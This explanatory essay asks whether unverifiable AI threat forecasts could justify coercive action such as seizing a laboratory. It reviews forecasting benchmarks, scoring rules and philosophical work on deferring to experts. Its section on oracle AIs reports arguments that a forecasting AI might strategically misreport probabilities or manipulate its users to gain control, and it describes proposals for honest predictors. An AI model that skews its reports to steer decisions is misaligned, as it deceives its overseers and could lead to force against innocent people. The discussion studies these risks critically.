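# Deferring to AI threat forecasts that humans cannot verify

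## What does it mean to act on a threat forecast that nobody can check?

A threat forecast is an estimate of how likely it is that some person, group or government will do serious harm within a given time. Police forces, armies and intelligence services routinely act on such forecasts, and someone involved can usually ask what they are based on. An AI system could come to forecast threats better than any human team, but the people who receive its forecasts might be unable to follow how it reached them. A forecast is an *unverifiable forecast* if the people asked to act on it cannot confirm its grounds for themselves before they must decide. People disagree about whether such a forecast could ever be enough to authorize *coercive action*, meaning force or the threat of force against people who have not consented to it, such as a raid, seizure, detention or strike.

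Suppose a government runs a forecasting system with a better record than any human team. The system estimates a 30% chance that a particular private laboratory will release an engineered pathogen within 60 days. Analysts with the same files would put the chance at 0.1%, and they cannot find out why the system's estimate is so much higher. Officials propose to seize the laboratory and detain its staff.

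The case is hypothetical, but it has become less far-fetched. By July 2026, AI models had probably matched superforecasters, people with some of the most accurate records in forecasting tournaments, on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two. In the example, the system's estimate is 300 times the analysts'. If the analysts are right, 999 of every 1,000 seizures in cases like this one would hit a laboratory where no release was coming, compared with 700 if the system is right. The other 300 would each stop a release.

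### What a probability forecast claims

Sixty quiet days would not show that a 30% forecast was wrong, since a correct 30% forecast leaves a 70% chance that nothing happens. But people can test a long series of forecasts. A forecaster has good *calibration* if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 30% of the events it gives a 30% chance should happen.

The usual way to score such a series comes from the weather service. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried about forecasters who hedged or played the scoring system and so forecast something other than what they expected. His remedy was to take the gap between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average the squares. Lower is better. Here are five invented forecasts:

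| Stated probability | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 70% | yes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| 60% | no | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 30% | no | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| 20% | no | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.59, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.118. Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. Someone who rounded the five forecasts to certainties (100%, 100%, 100%, 0%, 0%) would be right four times out of five and still do worse than the original forecaster, with 0.20, because the one confident miss costs a full point. (Brier's own formula also counted the gap for the event *not* happening, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double these.)

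The score rewards candour, and a line of algebra shows why. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but reports *q*. The expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the report, so the expected penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. If a system assigns a 30% probability to the threat, its expected penalty is 0.21 if it reports 30%, and 0.57 if it reports 90% to prompt the officials to act. This gives the system a reason to report honestly only if its sole aim is to minimize the penalty.

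Calibration and the Brier score measure different things. A forecaster who said 40% for each of the five events would be perfectly calibrated, since two of the five happened, but would score 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 earned by saying 50% every time. A forecaster can also rank cases well but give the wrong probabilities. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain was more frequent when the stated probability was higher, but it fell only about half the time when the forecasters had said 80% or more. It fell about one time in ten when they had said 20 to 39%, so a 30% forecast from a similar forecaster would mean about a 10% chance.

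The outcome at this one laboratory could hardly settle who was right. A release within the sixty days would favour the system's forecast of 30% over the analysts' 0.1% by 300 to 1, but sixty days without one would favour the analysts by only about 1.4 to 1 (0.999 against 0.7).

### Why nobody can check it

One obstacle to checking a forecast is that a system that has learned from data may combine thousands of weak signals in a way that no one can restate as an argument. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that machine learning is typically opaque even to experts, who may not know how the system identified a pattern or what the pattern is. It also cites Henry Kissinger's worry that democratic decision-making is in trouble if it relies on a system that is supposedly superior to people but cannot explain its decisions. Having the files does not help the analysts in the example follow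 the system's reasoning.

Other people cannot even begin to check a forecast because they never see the evidence. It may be secret, or there may be too much of it for anyone to read. Even strong evidence may be kept secret, because sharing it can be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but few will listen unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the dangerous knowledge. Similarly, a judge who asked why this particular laboratory was dangerous might get an answer that also explained how to cause the harm.

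The last obstacle to checking the forecast is acting on it. If the police seize the laboratory and no release follows, that result is expected whether the forecast was right or wrong. The only test was whether a release would happen without intervention, and the seizure makes that impossible to observe.

These obstacles are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. A government can partly address secrecy by clearing more people to read the files, and it can address volume by hiring more readers or having the system point to the most important pages. None of this helps if the reasoning is opaque even to someone with access to all the files. Whether a forecast can be checked also depends on who is checking it. The same forecast may be opaque to the analysts, secret from the court, and both opaque to and secret from the detainees.

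### Believing, acting and having the right to act

Whether to believe the forecast is a question about evidence. An official who adopts the system's 30% because the system gave it, without being able to confirm it, is practising *deference*. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) examines in isolation when it is rational to defer to an AI that is more accurate than human experts. The official might accept the 30%, stay at 0.1%, or land somewhere between, and may still not know whether to order a raid.

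Whether to act also depends on how bad a seizure would be compared with a release. The *action threshold* is the probability of a release above which acting has a lower expected harm than waiting. If we assume, crudely, that a seizure always prevents a release and does the same harm whether or not one was coming, the threshold is the harm from the seizure divided by the harm from the release. If a release would be 100 times as bad as the seizure, the threshold is 1%, so the system's estimate supports a seizure and the analysts' 0.1% does not. If it would be 10,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01%, and both estimates support a seizure. On these assumptions, the disagreement changes the answer only when a release is between about 3 and 1,000 times as bad as a seizure.

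This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to settle the decision by comparing expected harms. An engineered pandemic could easily be more than 1,000 times as bad as one wrongful seizure, and the calculation would then favor raiding every laboratory that analysts gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing such a pandemic, with or without an AI system. Crude assumptions explain some of the discomfort with this conclusion, but not all of it. Seizures sometimes fail, repeated seizures do harm that a single one does not, and inspecting or monitoring the laboratory may provide most of the safety with much less harm.

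Acting on a forecast that nobody can check raises the question of who has the right to use force, and what evidence they need to justify it. A meteorologist may know better than the mayor that the river will flood, but that knowledge doesn't give the meteorologist the mayor's authority to order an evacuation. If the government seized a laboratory because of such a forecast, the staff could fairly say they are owed more justification than a prediction that is probably right. Someone can believe the forecast and think a seizure is the best policy, yet deny that anybody is entitled to carry it out on this basis. It is also possible to hold that the government has the authority but would be foolish to use it.

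People easily confuse these questions because "the model said so" can seem to answer all of them. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes institutions that already delegate judgment to systems whose reasoning they cannot fully examine, and argues that "the model said so" cannot end the discussion when the consequences are serious. If the model has a strong enough record, that may be a good reason to believe its forecast, but it explains almost nothing to a detained person who asks why they are being held.

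### Where the problem came from

Writers on advanced AI reached this problem while looking for safe ways to use systems smarter than their makers. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined one candidate in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), the *oracle*, which is an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. People take any action that follows. The forecasting system in the laboratory example is an oracle in this sense.

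An AI that only makes forecasts is attractive because humans still decide what to do. The value of that control depends on whether they can judge the forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, argue that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers to gain more control over the world. Such a system is a *strategic forecaster*, meaning that it chooses its statements to pass a test or influence a decision rather than to report what it believes. If officials always defer to its forecasts, it can send the police to a laboratory as surely as if it commanded them.

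*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an oracle AI that estimates probabilities from a fixed body of data and is never rewarded in training for the consequences of its answers. This is meant to remove any incentive to influence events through those answers. Separate code, which people can audit, handles any action and withholds answers that look too dangerous to release. The paper proves that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The main argument is that serious harm would require coordinated errors across many answers, and nothing in the training pushes towards that coordination.

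Even if the assumptions hold, the laboratory's staff could still be harmed by error or misuse. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a plain-language account from the nonprofit behind the work, lists one-off honest mistakes and deliberate human misuse among the things the argument does not cover. One honest mistake is enough to get the wrong people detained. A disinterested predictor would be a real gain because officials could stop asking whether the system has a goal of shutting the laboratory, but they would still have to ask whether its forecast was right.

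*Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, explores a much bolder proposal. A mildly superhuman AI with surveillance powers would protect people from dangerous uses of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology, and would hold off runaway machine intelligence, perhaps until humanity understood how to make it go well. Goertzel's popular version, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), gives more detail. The system would have worldwide surveillance, control of a massive contingent of robots, a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its other goals, and an obligation to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. The AI would both forecast threats and act on them. People would be involved mainly at the start, when either one party installs the nanny without asking anyone else or the most powerful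 governments agree to install it together.

Goertzel does not expect people to check the AI nanny's judgments. Asked how it would spot a dangerous invention in time, he compares it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. He does include a safeguard, a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. But the nanny has to predict what that majority would think, and nobody can check that forecast either. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* summarizes a more general objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, that making a nanny safe would mean solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI. The nanny was supposed to give people time to solve those problems.

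Bostrom's 2019 paper describes a system in which a person decides whether an AI's warning leads to force. He hypothesizes that some future invention may make mass destruction so easy that civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless states can stop nearly every attempt beforehand. In his most intensive version of such policing, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. When the AI flags something suspicious, a human "freedom officer" looks at the feed and decides what to do. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone, and an arrest may follow if the wearer ignores repeated warnings. The AI only directs the officer's attention, and because the officer can see the same feed, he can check the warning much better than the analysts in the laboratory case can. The check would be weak,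 though, if the AI were reacting to a pattern that no one can see on a screen.

Bostrom also mentions a cruder measure for states without universal monitoring, which is closer to the laboratory case. They might imprison people in advance whenever "some set of unreliable indicators" put the chance that someone will attempt to destroy a city, or worse, above 1%. He thinks that after a few cities had been lost, the public would probably support holding a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, roughly the ratio that a correct 1% forecast implies. He does not endorse the policy or reach an overall judgment on whether the protection would be worth the danger of despotism. In a note, he describes a milder version that would only bar such weak suspects from the equipment and materials they would need. If the feared release were on that scale, a 1% rule would imprison the laboratory's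 staff if the state relied on the system's forecast, but not if it relied on the analysts'.

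## How well do AI systems forecast today, and does that skill extend to threats?

The laboratory example assumes a system that forecasts threats better than any human team, and nobody has published evidence that such a system exists. Researchers have mostly tested AI systems on general forecasting questions about elections, interest rates, car deliveries and conflict. The best systems are now about as accurate as the best people on these questions. It is much less clear whether that skill would help an official deciding about the laboratory.

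### ForecastBench and the dispute over parity

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, which uses two kinds of question. Software writes the *dataset questions* from regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of political violence. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and more often concern one-off events. The strongest entrants are more than plain chatbots. For example, Cassi AI's system, which led the table in July 2026, splits each question into sub-questions, searches for recent news and gathers forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews the reasoning and produces the final forecast.

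That month the institute compared the leading systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. It calculated p-values, which give the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if both sides were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. A high p-value does not prove equality, and a value of 0.14 could also occur if the humans were slightly better but the test was too small to show it. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In July Cassi's system also ranked above them on market questions, which no named system had done before.

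Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that by autumn the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 overall and the best specialized AI scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61. These scores use a version of the Brier score on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% probability to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

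The humans behind that 68.9 made their forecasts in July 2024. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects that these people worked largely alone and updated little, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment's Warren Hatch adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters and the newer AI systems have answered no questions in common, which the institute confirmed. The scoring tries to correct for how hard each side's questions were, but the institute warned in July that this extrapolation "grows less reliable over time" and promised new superforecaster predictions in the autumn. Harford reported in October that it was still gathering human forecasts, and it does not seem to have published the new comparison by early December.

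The comparison may also put AI systems at a disadvantage. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it compares a single AI with the median of a crowd, which is typically more accurate than any particular member. This matters less for a system like Cassi's, which pools several models.

A more technical objection is that a system could score respectably on market questions by repeating the market's price, which entrants see as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and complains that nobody had checked whether the top systems do the same. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that repeating the price would score 70.93 on market questions, as of August. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse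 than the price, and none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it demonstrably, scoring 5.67 and 4.67 points higher.

The institute had already disclosed that seeing the market price helps, and it publishes a leaderboard that leaves out the models that saw it. It told Dominus that the price is the right benchmark for tournament entrants because they have tools and other aids. The superforecasters saw the price too, and one of them wrote that the current 36% seemed about right. The claim of parity therefore still holds, but on market questions it means that AI and superforecasters were equally good at improving on a price they could see. The institute's own baseline models, which are weaker than Cassi's system, scored 68.1 on market questions when they saw the price. Without it they scored 51.5, hardly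 better than answering 50% every time. A forecast of whether one private laboratory will release a pathogen would not have this help, because no market quotes those odds.

Scores from different months are also hard to compare. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed, because the index depends on the difficulty of the whole question pool, which had increased.

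### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison. In its FutureEval tournaments, bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and combines their forecasts, usually by taking the median. It combines the professionals' forecasts the same way. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

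| Season | Bot team's score per question | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the last of these on 1 December. The gap of 0.26 points is tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The near-tie holds only for a few well-chosen bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so a government that bought an average bot would get much worse forecasts.

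Metaculus's breakdown of the spring results by question type shows that the bots trailed by 2.51 points on the 63 yes-or-no questions and led by 3.47 on the 21 numeric ones. Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from samples this small, but the difference is worth tracking because questions about threats can be yes-or-no questions, such as "will this laboratory release a pathogen within 60 days?"

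The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest in which people and bots compete on about fifty questions each season. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander's July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that humans took the first two places in the spring and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August, with the contest still running, a bot called laertes led by 661 points to 621 and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville compares such contests to exhibition matches.

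A high rank in the Cup can overstate a forecaster's skill, because many entrants answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, reports that one of the site's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but 33rd of 54 among entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites the Cup and ForecastBench as evidence that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional questions. The FutureEval results are better evidence that AI equals top humans than that it beats them.

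### What carries over to political violence

De Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, largely because of how much research the models can do. He says a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. This capacity for research would help an intelligence agency that has more files than its staff can read.

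But nobody was hiding the Ethiopian results, whereas a group planning an attack hides its plans and may plant false evidence if it learns what the system looks for. Some tournament questions involve secret plans, such as whether the United States would attack Iran, but few involve a small group that must go unnoticed to succeed. Hatch lists geopolitics and strategic risk among the areas where data are sparse and nobody has tested AI head-to-head against superforecasters.

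The direct evidence on political violence is thin. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B whether conflict deaths in each of 22 countries would rise more than 30% above their recent level in a given 30-day window. A simple statistical model that used eleven features of the recent violence, but not the country's identity, did better overall than either. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 test cases from the countries that English-language media covered least relative to their level of violence. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from the most heavily covered countries, so it missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

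The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the language models got only a country and a date while the statistical model got recent death counts. But both language models did worse overall when Nemkova added three months of event counts to their prompts. Both date from 2024 and neither could search for news, so the result is weak evidence about the systems now at the top of the leaderboards. In the most heavily covered countries, the statistical model caught all five escalations but also raised about 17 false alarms, so a government that used force at every alarm would have been wrong more than three-quarters of the time.

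Testing newer models on past wars is difficult because their training data may include the outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that telling a model to ignore what it learned in training does not reliably make it respond as it would without that information. It also cites a study in which models revised their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when given new evidence, which would be a problem in a crisis.

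AI may be useful for forecasting threats well before it is the best forecaster available. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) tested four open language models, without search, on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Some of the questions were about conflict. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the models' forecasts with the existing ones improved on the existing forecasts' score by 3.35%.

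The mathematics is short. If *g* is the existing forecast and *f* is the AI's, the mixture is

*g* + *λ*(*f* − *g*),

where *λ* sets how far to move towards the AI. The best *λ* is above zero when the AI tends to disagree in the right direction, going higher where the existing forecast was too low and lower where it was too high. In the laboratory case, a *λ* of 0.1 would combine the analysts' 0.1% and the system's 30% into about 3.1%. That is still enough for a seizure if a release would be 100 times as bad, though not if it would be only 20 times as bad.

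Officials would have to estimate *λ* from past cases with known outcomes, but they have very few for engineered pathogens. Tiwari and colleagues found that showing a model the existing forecast first roughly halved what it added, so an agency should get the system's estimate before telling it what the analysts think.

### New technology, distant dates and the effects of acting

Metaculus tells its own bots to "put extra weight on the status quo", since the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most tournament questions, but it is riskier for threats from new technology, where past frequencies may be a poor guide.

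Alexander gives an example of forecasters underestimating how fast AI advances. He reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. One such miss is weak evidence of bias, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But he says top forecasters have made the same mistake every year, which looks more like bias than bad luck. Some of the experts he spoke to do not think there is a problem. If forecasts about engineered pathogens are also too low, the analysts' 0.1% deserves at least as much suspicion as the system's 30%.

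Evidence of AI forecasting skill is also weak for distant dates. Most tournament questions resolve within months, so the laboratory's 60 days are within the tested range, but a forecast that some group will be dangerous in ten years is not. Astral Codex Ten notes that there is less data on how AI forecasters handle long-term or truly weird events. Alexander asked two of them about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, a cause his own movement was funding. They put the probability at 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was outside their competence, and admitted that this was "a bad look" for someone who wanted people to trust them. Officials who disliked a threat forecast, or the people it named, could make the same excuse, and it would be hard to show they were wrong without a record on similar questions.

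Officials also need to know what would happen if they acted. This requires *conditional* questions, such as how likely a release is if inspectors visit the laboratory. About a year before Alexander's November post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The experts he spoke to thought AI still trailed top superforecasters on these questions, but they expect gradual improvement and are working on a better measure.

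Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose inspectors mostly visit laboratories that already look dangerous. Releases might then be more common at inspected laboratories than at others, even if inspections prevent many of them. A *causal* forecast would isolate the effect of the inspection itself. A system could attempt this by forecasting every combination of relevant background facts, then comparing combinations that differ only in whether inspectors came. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, Alexander writes, but there are no studies of how well it works. The institute is studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows. That could show whether a system grasps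 causes in a game, but it would be weaker evidence that the system can predict the effects of a real raid.

### Could AI pull far ahead of people?

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software tools. They argue that chance limits how accurate any forecast can be, and that skilled humans are already close to that limit. They think chess is different because human limitations there are severe.

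So far the prediction stands, because AI has matched people but not outperformed them. The FutureEval bots gained almost 19 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, then only one more by the summer. That slowdown would fit a ceiling, but it covers only one season, and the change was too small to tell from noise. The main evidence against the prediction is how quickly AI closed the gap. In July Alexander expected bots to be well beyond the best humans within a year if the trend continued, and he thought two years would be enough to settle the question. Today's best ForecastBench scores are 31 points short of perfect, which fits either view because nobody knows how much of that shortfall is due to chance and how much to a lack of skill that no forecaster has yet.

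Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is also stronger for some threats than for others. Whether a border dispute becomes a war may depend on decisions that nobody has made yet, but whether a laboratory is preparing a release may depend largely on past events that left traces across purchase records, messages and travel logs. Finding and connecting those traces is much more like the tasks at which humans are severely limited. Kapoor and Narayanan could therefore be right about wars and elections even if an AI system were far better than people at spotting a plot already under way.

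Researchers have not yet publicly shown that any AI system is a superhuman threat forecaster. AI systems can forecast faster and more cheaply than humans. One from the company FutureSearch answered one of Alexander's questions in five minutes for $8, citing 212 sources. But their accuracy is not yet superhuman, even on ordinary questions, and there seems to be no public test of how accurately they can forecast hidden plots by particular people. An official who received the 30% forecast today could reasonably assume that the forecaster is as good as the best humans on familiar questions, but that its skill on this kind of question is unknown.

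## When is it rational to believe a forecaster one cannot check?

Even if the officials have reason to think the system is more accurate than their analysts on questions like this one, they still have to decide how far to move from the analysts' 0.1% towards the system's 30%. Philosophers have studied this problem for decades, mostly with human experts such as doctors in mind.

### Treating a forecaster as an expert

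To treat someone as an expert about an event, in the formal sense, is to let their probability set one's own. If *A* is the event, the rule is

P(*A* | the expert's probability for *A* is *p*) = *p*.

The left side is one's own probability for *A* after learning the expert's probability. An official who starts at 0.1% and treats the system as an expert moves to 30% on learning that the system's probability is 30%, and would move to 2% if it were 2%. The rule does not use the official's earlier probability.

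Deferring in this way makes sense only if the expert has all of the official's evidence, or better evidence. Suppose the official knows that the laboratory's strange purchases are for a secret government vaccine programme, and the system does not. He should then adopt the probability the system would give if it knew about the programme, ideally by giving it that fact and running it again. The rule also assumes that the official learns the expert's real probability. A strategic forecaster might report 30% when its own estimate was 0.1%, and the *p* in the rule would then be 0.1%.

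Experts who doubt themselves cause a more technical problem. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert *modest* if it is less than certain that it deserves deference, and they point out that the most popular rules for deferring to an expert become inconsistent for modest experts. Suppose someone learns the statement "the probabilities to follow are the ones on this list". They must then be certain of it, but the rule also tells them to copy the list, and a modest expert's list gives that statement a probability below 100%.

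An official can still copy a single forecast about a single laboratory, but trusting an expert has to mean something looser than copying all of the expert's forecasts. *Local Trust* describes an adviser, Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75%. Someone could still make a better choice by using her probabilities as a guide than by relying on their own, even without matching hers exactly. Similarly, suppose the officials think that events the system puts at 30% happen 20% of the time. Under the Brier score, reporting 30% adds 0.01 to the smallest possible expected penalty, while reporting the analysts' 0.1% adds about 0.04. The system's forecast would be too high but still much better than the analysts'.

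### How a layperson can judge an expert

The officials need some reason to think the system is an expert. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree without becoming an expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts' competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

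Arguments are of limited help, even from human experts, because a layperson usually cannot judge their technical premises. Goldman thinks a layperson can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. He considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign of expertise, since a well-coached witness can give them too. Language models reply quickly and smoothly on almost any subject, even when they are wrong, so officials would learn little about the laboratory by watching the system out-argue the analysts.

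Agreement from other experts adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose an alarm from one system is eight times as likely if the laboratory is dangerous as if it is harmless. An alarm from a second, fully independent system of the same quality would multiply the strength of the evidence by eight again, to 64. But Goldman proves that the second system's agreement adds nothing if it is just as likely to go along with the first when the first is wrong as when it is right, as a guru's devoted followers would be. A second system that joins the first in 90% of correct alarms and 60% of false ones would multiply the strength of the evidence by 1.5, to 12. Agreement among copies of one model, or among models trained on much the same data, may add almost as little as agreement among the guru's followers.

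In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower can add evidence in at least one way. If a foreign agency tested ten systems and chose this one, its choice is evidence of the system's quality, even if the agency now repeats every forecast the system makes. Officials should count that evidence only once, not each time the agency repeats a forecast.

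Credentials give officials little reason to trust an AI forecaster whose methods no human can follow. An examiner who certifies a doctor checks that the doctor has mastered methods the profession already understands, and no human examiner can do this for such a system. Examiners could inspect its data and its scores, but the scores are just its track record. Another AI could appraise its reasoning, but officials would then need a reason to trust that AI.

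Officials can still get some evidence about a forecaster's interests. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Officials can similarly find out who built the forecasting system, who pays for it and whether any of them competes with the laboratory, but finding out whether the system has goals of its own is much harder.

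Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. He gives the example of a prediction that an eclipse will occur in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only an expert can judge the prediction today, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it on the day. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a layperson can infer that they know something, without knowing how they know it. This kind of evidence suits an AI forecaster well, because an AI can answer thousands of test questions and so build a longer record than almost any human expert.

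Some philosophers doubt that laypeople can use such evidence well. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that it will not reliably lead them to better-justified judgments when experts disagree. This doubt has less force here than in a typical dispute between scientists because officials, unlike jurors and newspaper readers, can commission a scored test of the system and the analysts. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to AI in general in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They want systems that people rely on for knowledge to demonstrate competence, make falsifiable claims and behave in ways that deserve trust.

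### Should the forecast replace one's own reasons?

An *epistemic authority* is a source so much better placed than oneself that its judgment deserves special weight in what one believes. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief should *replace* one's own reasons on the matter, a view known as *preemption*. Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of the same name, explains that her argument starts from a self-reflective person who asks how she should get her beliefs, and concludes that this person is committed to believing some things on authority. On this view, an official who accepts the system as an authority should adopt its 30% and stop weighing the analysts' reasons against it.

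The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an official and the system answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The system gets 90 right, the official gets 70, and their errors are independent. On average, both are right on 63 questions, only the system on 27, only the official on 7, and neither on 3. If the official always adopts the system's answer, she gets 90 right. If she sticks to her own answer in half of their 34 disagreements, chosen at random, she gets 80. She could beat 90 only by recognizing some of the 7 questions that only she gets right, and the example gives her no way to do that.

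On the rival *total evidence* view, the authority's judgment is one more reason, often a very strong one, to weigh with everything else. In the same 100 questions, the system is right 63 times out of 66 (about 95%) when the official agrees with it, and 27 times out of 34 (about 79%) when she disagrees. If she ignores her own view, she will be 90% confident in every answer, for a Brier score of 0.090. If she uses her view to adjust her confidence, her score improves to 0.084. Preemption therefore leads her to the same answers, but with less accurate confidence in them. Tiwari and colleagues similarly found that mixing a less accurate forecast into a more accurate one improved it in real forecasts.

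This benefit depends on the official having something to add. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority*, a workshop paper defending a limited form of preemption, that an authority's belief typically results from a better evaluation of the layperson's own evidence. Once she learns what the authority believes, she should therefore stop relying on that evidence directly. If the system has read the analysts' files and an official lowers its 30% forecast because the files look innocent, he counts the files twice. This is a good reason not to adjust the forecast for the files, but it does not apply to anything the system has not seen. If the system is opaque, officials may not know what it has taken into account.

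Critics of preemption often object that it seems to require a patient to believe a trusted doctor who tells her to take 4,000 pills every hour. *Preemptive Authority* replies that outrageousness alone is no reason to reject an expert's judgment, since some outrageous judgments are true, but that preemptionists have other grounds for rejecting some of them. One plausible ground is that the patient is even more certain that 4,000 pills would be harmful than that the doctor is competent, so the advice should make her doubt the doctor. The 30% forecast is surprising, but it gives the official no such reason to doubt the system. The official would have one if the system had named a laboratory that the official knew had burned down last year.

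Another objection, from *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), is that preemption gives particularly problematic results when the layperson and the authority already agree, perhaps most clearly when both hold the belief for the same reasons. An analyst who could explain why a laboratory was harmless would have to replace that explanation with the mere fact that the system's forecast was the same.

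Preemptionists disagree about why it is rational to let an authority's judgment replace one's other reasons. *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts such replacement but argues that Zagzebski was wrong to justify it by analogy with political authority. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing something on its authority. *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (Grundmann, 2026), the most recent book-length defence of expert authority, aims to take experts seriously without exempting them from laypeople's rational scrutiny.

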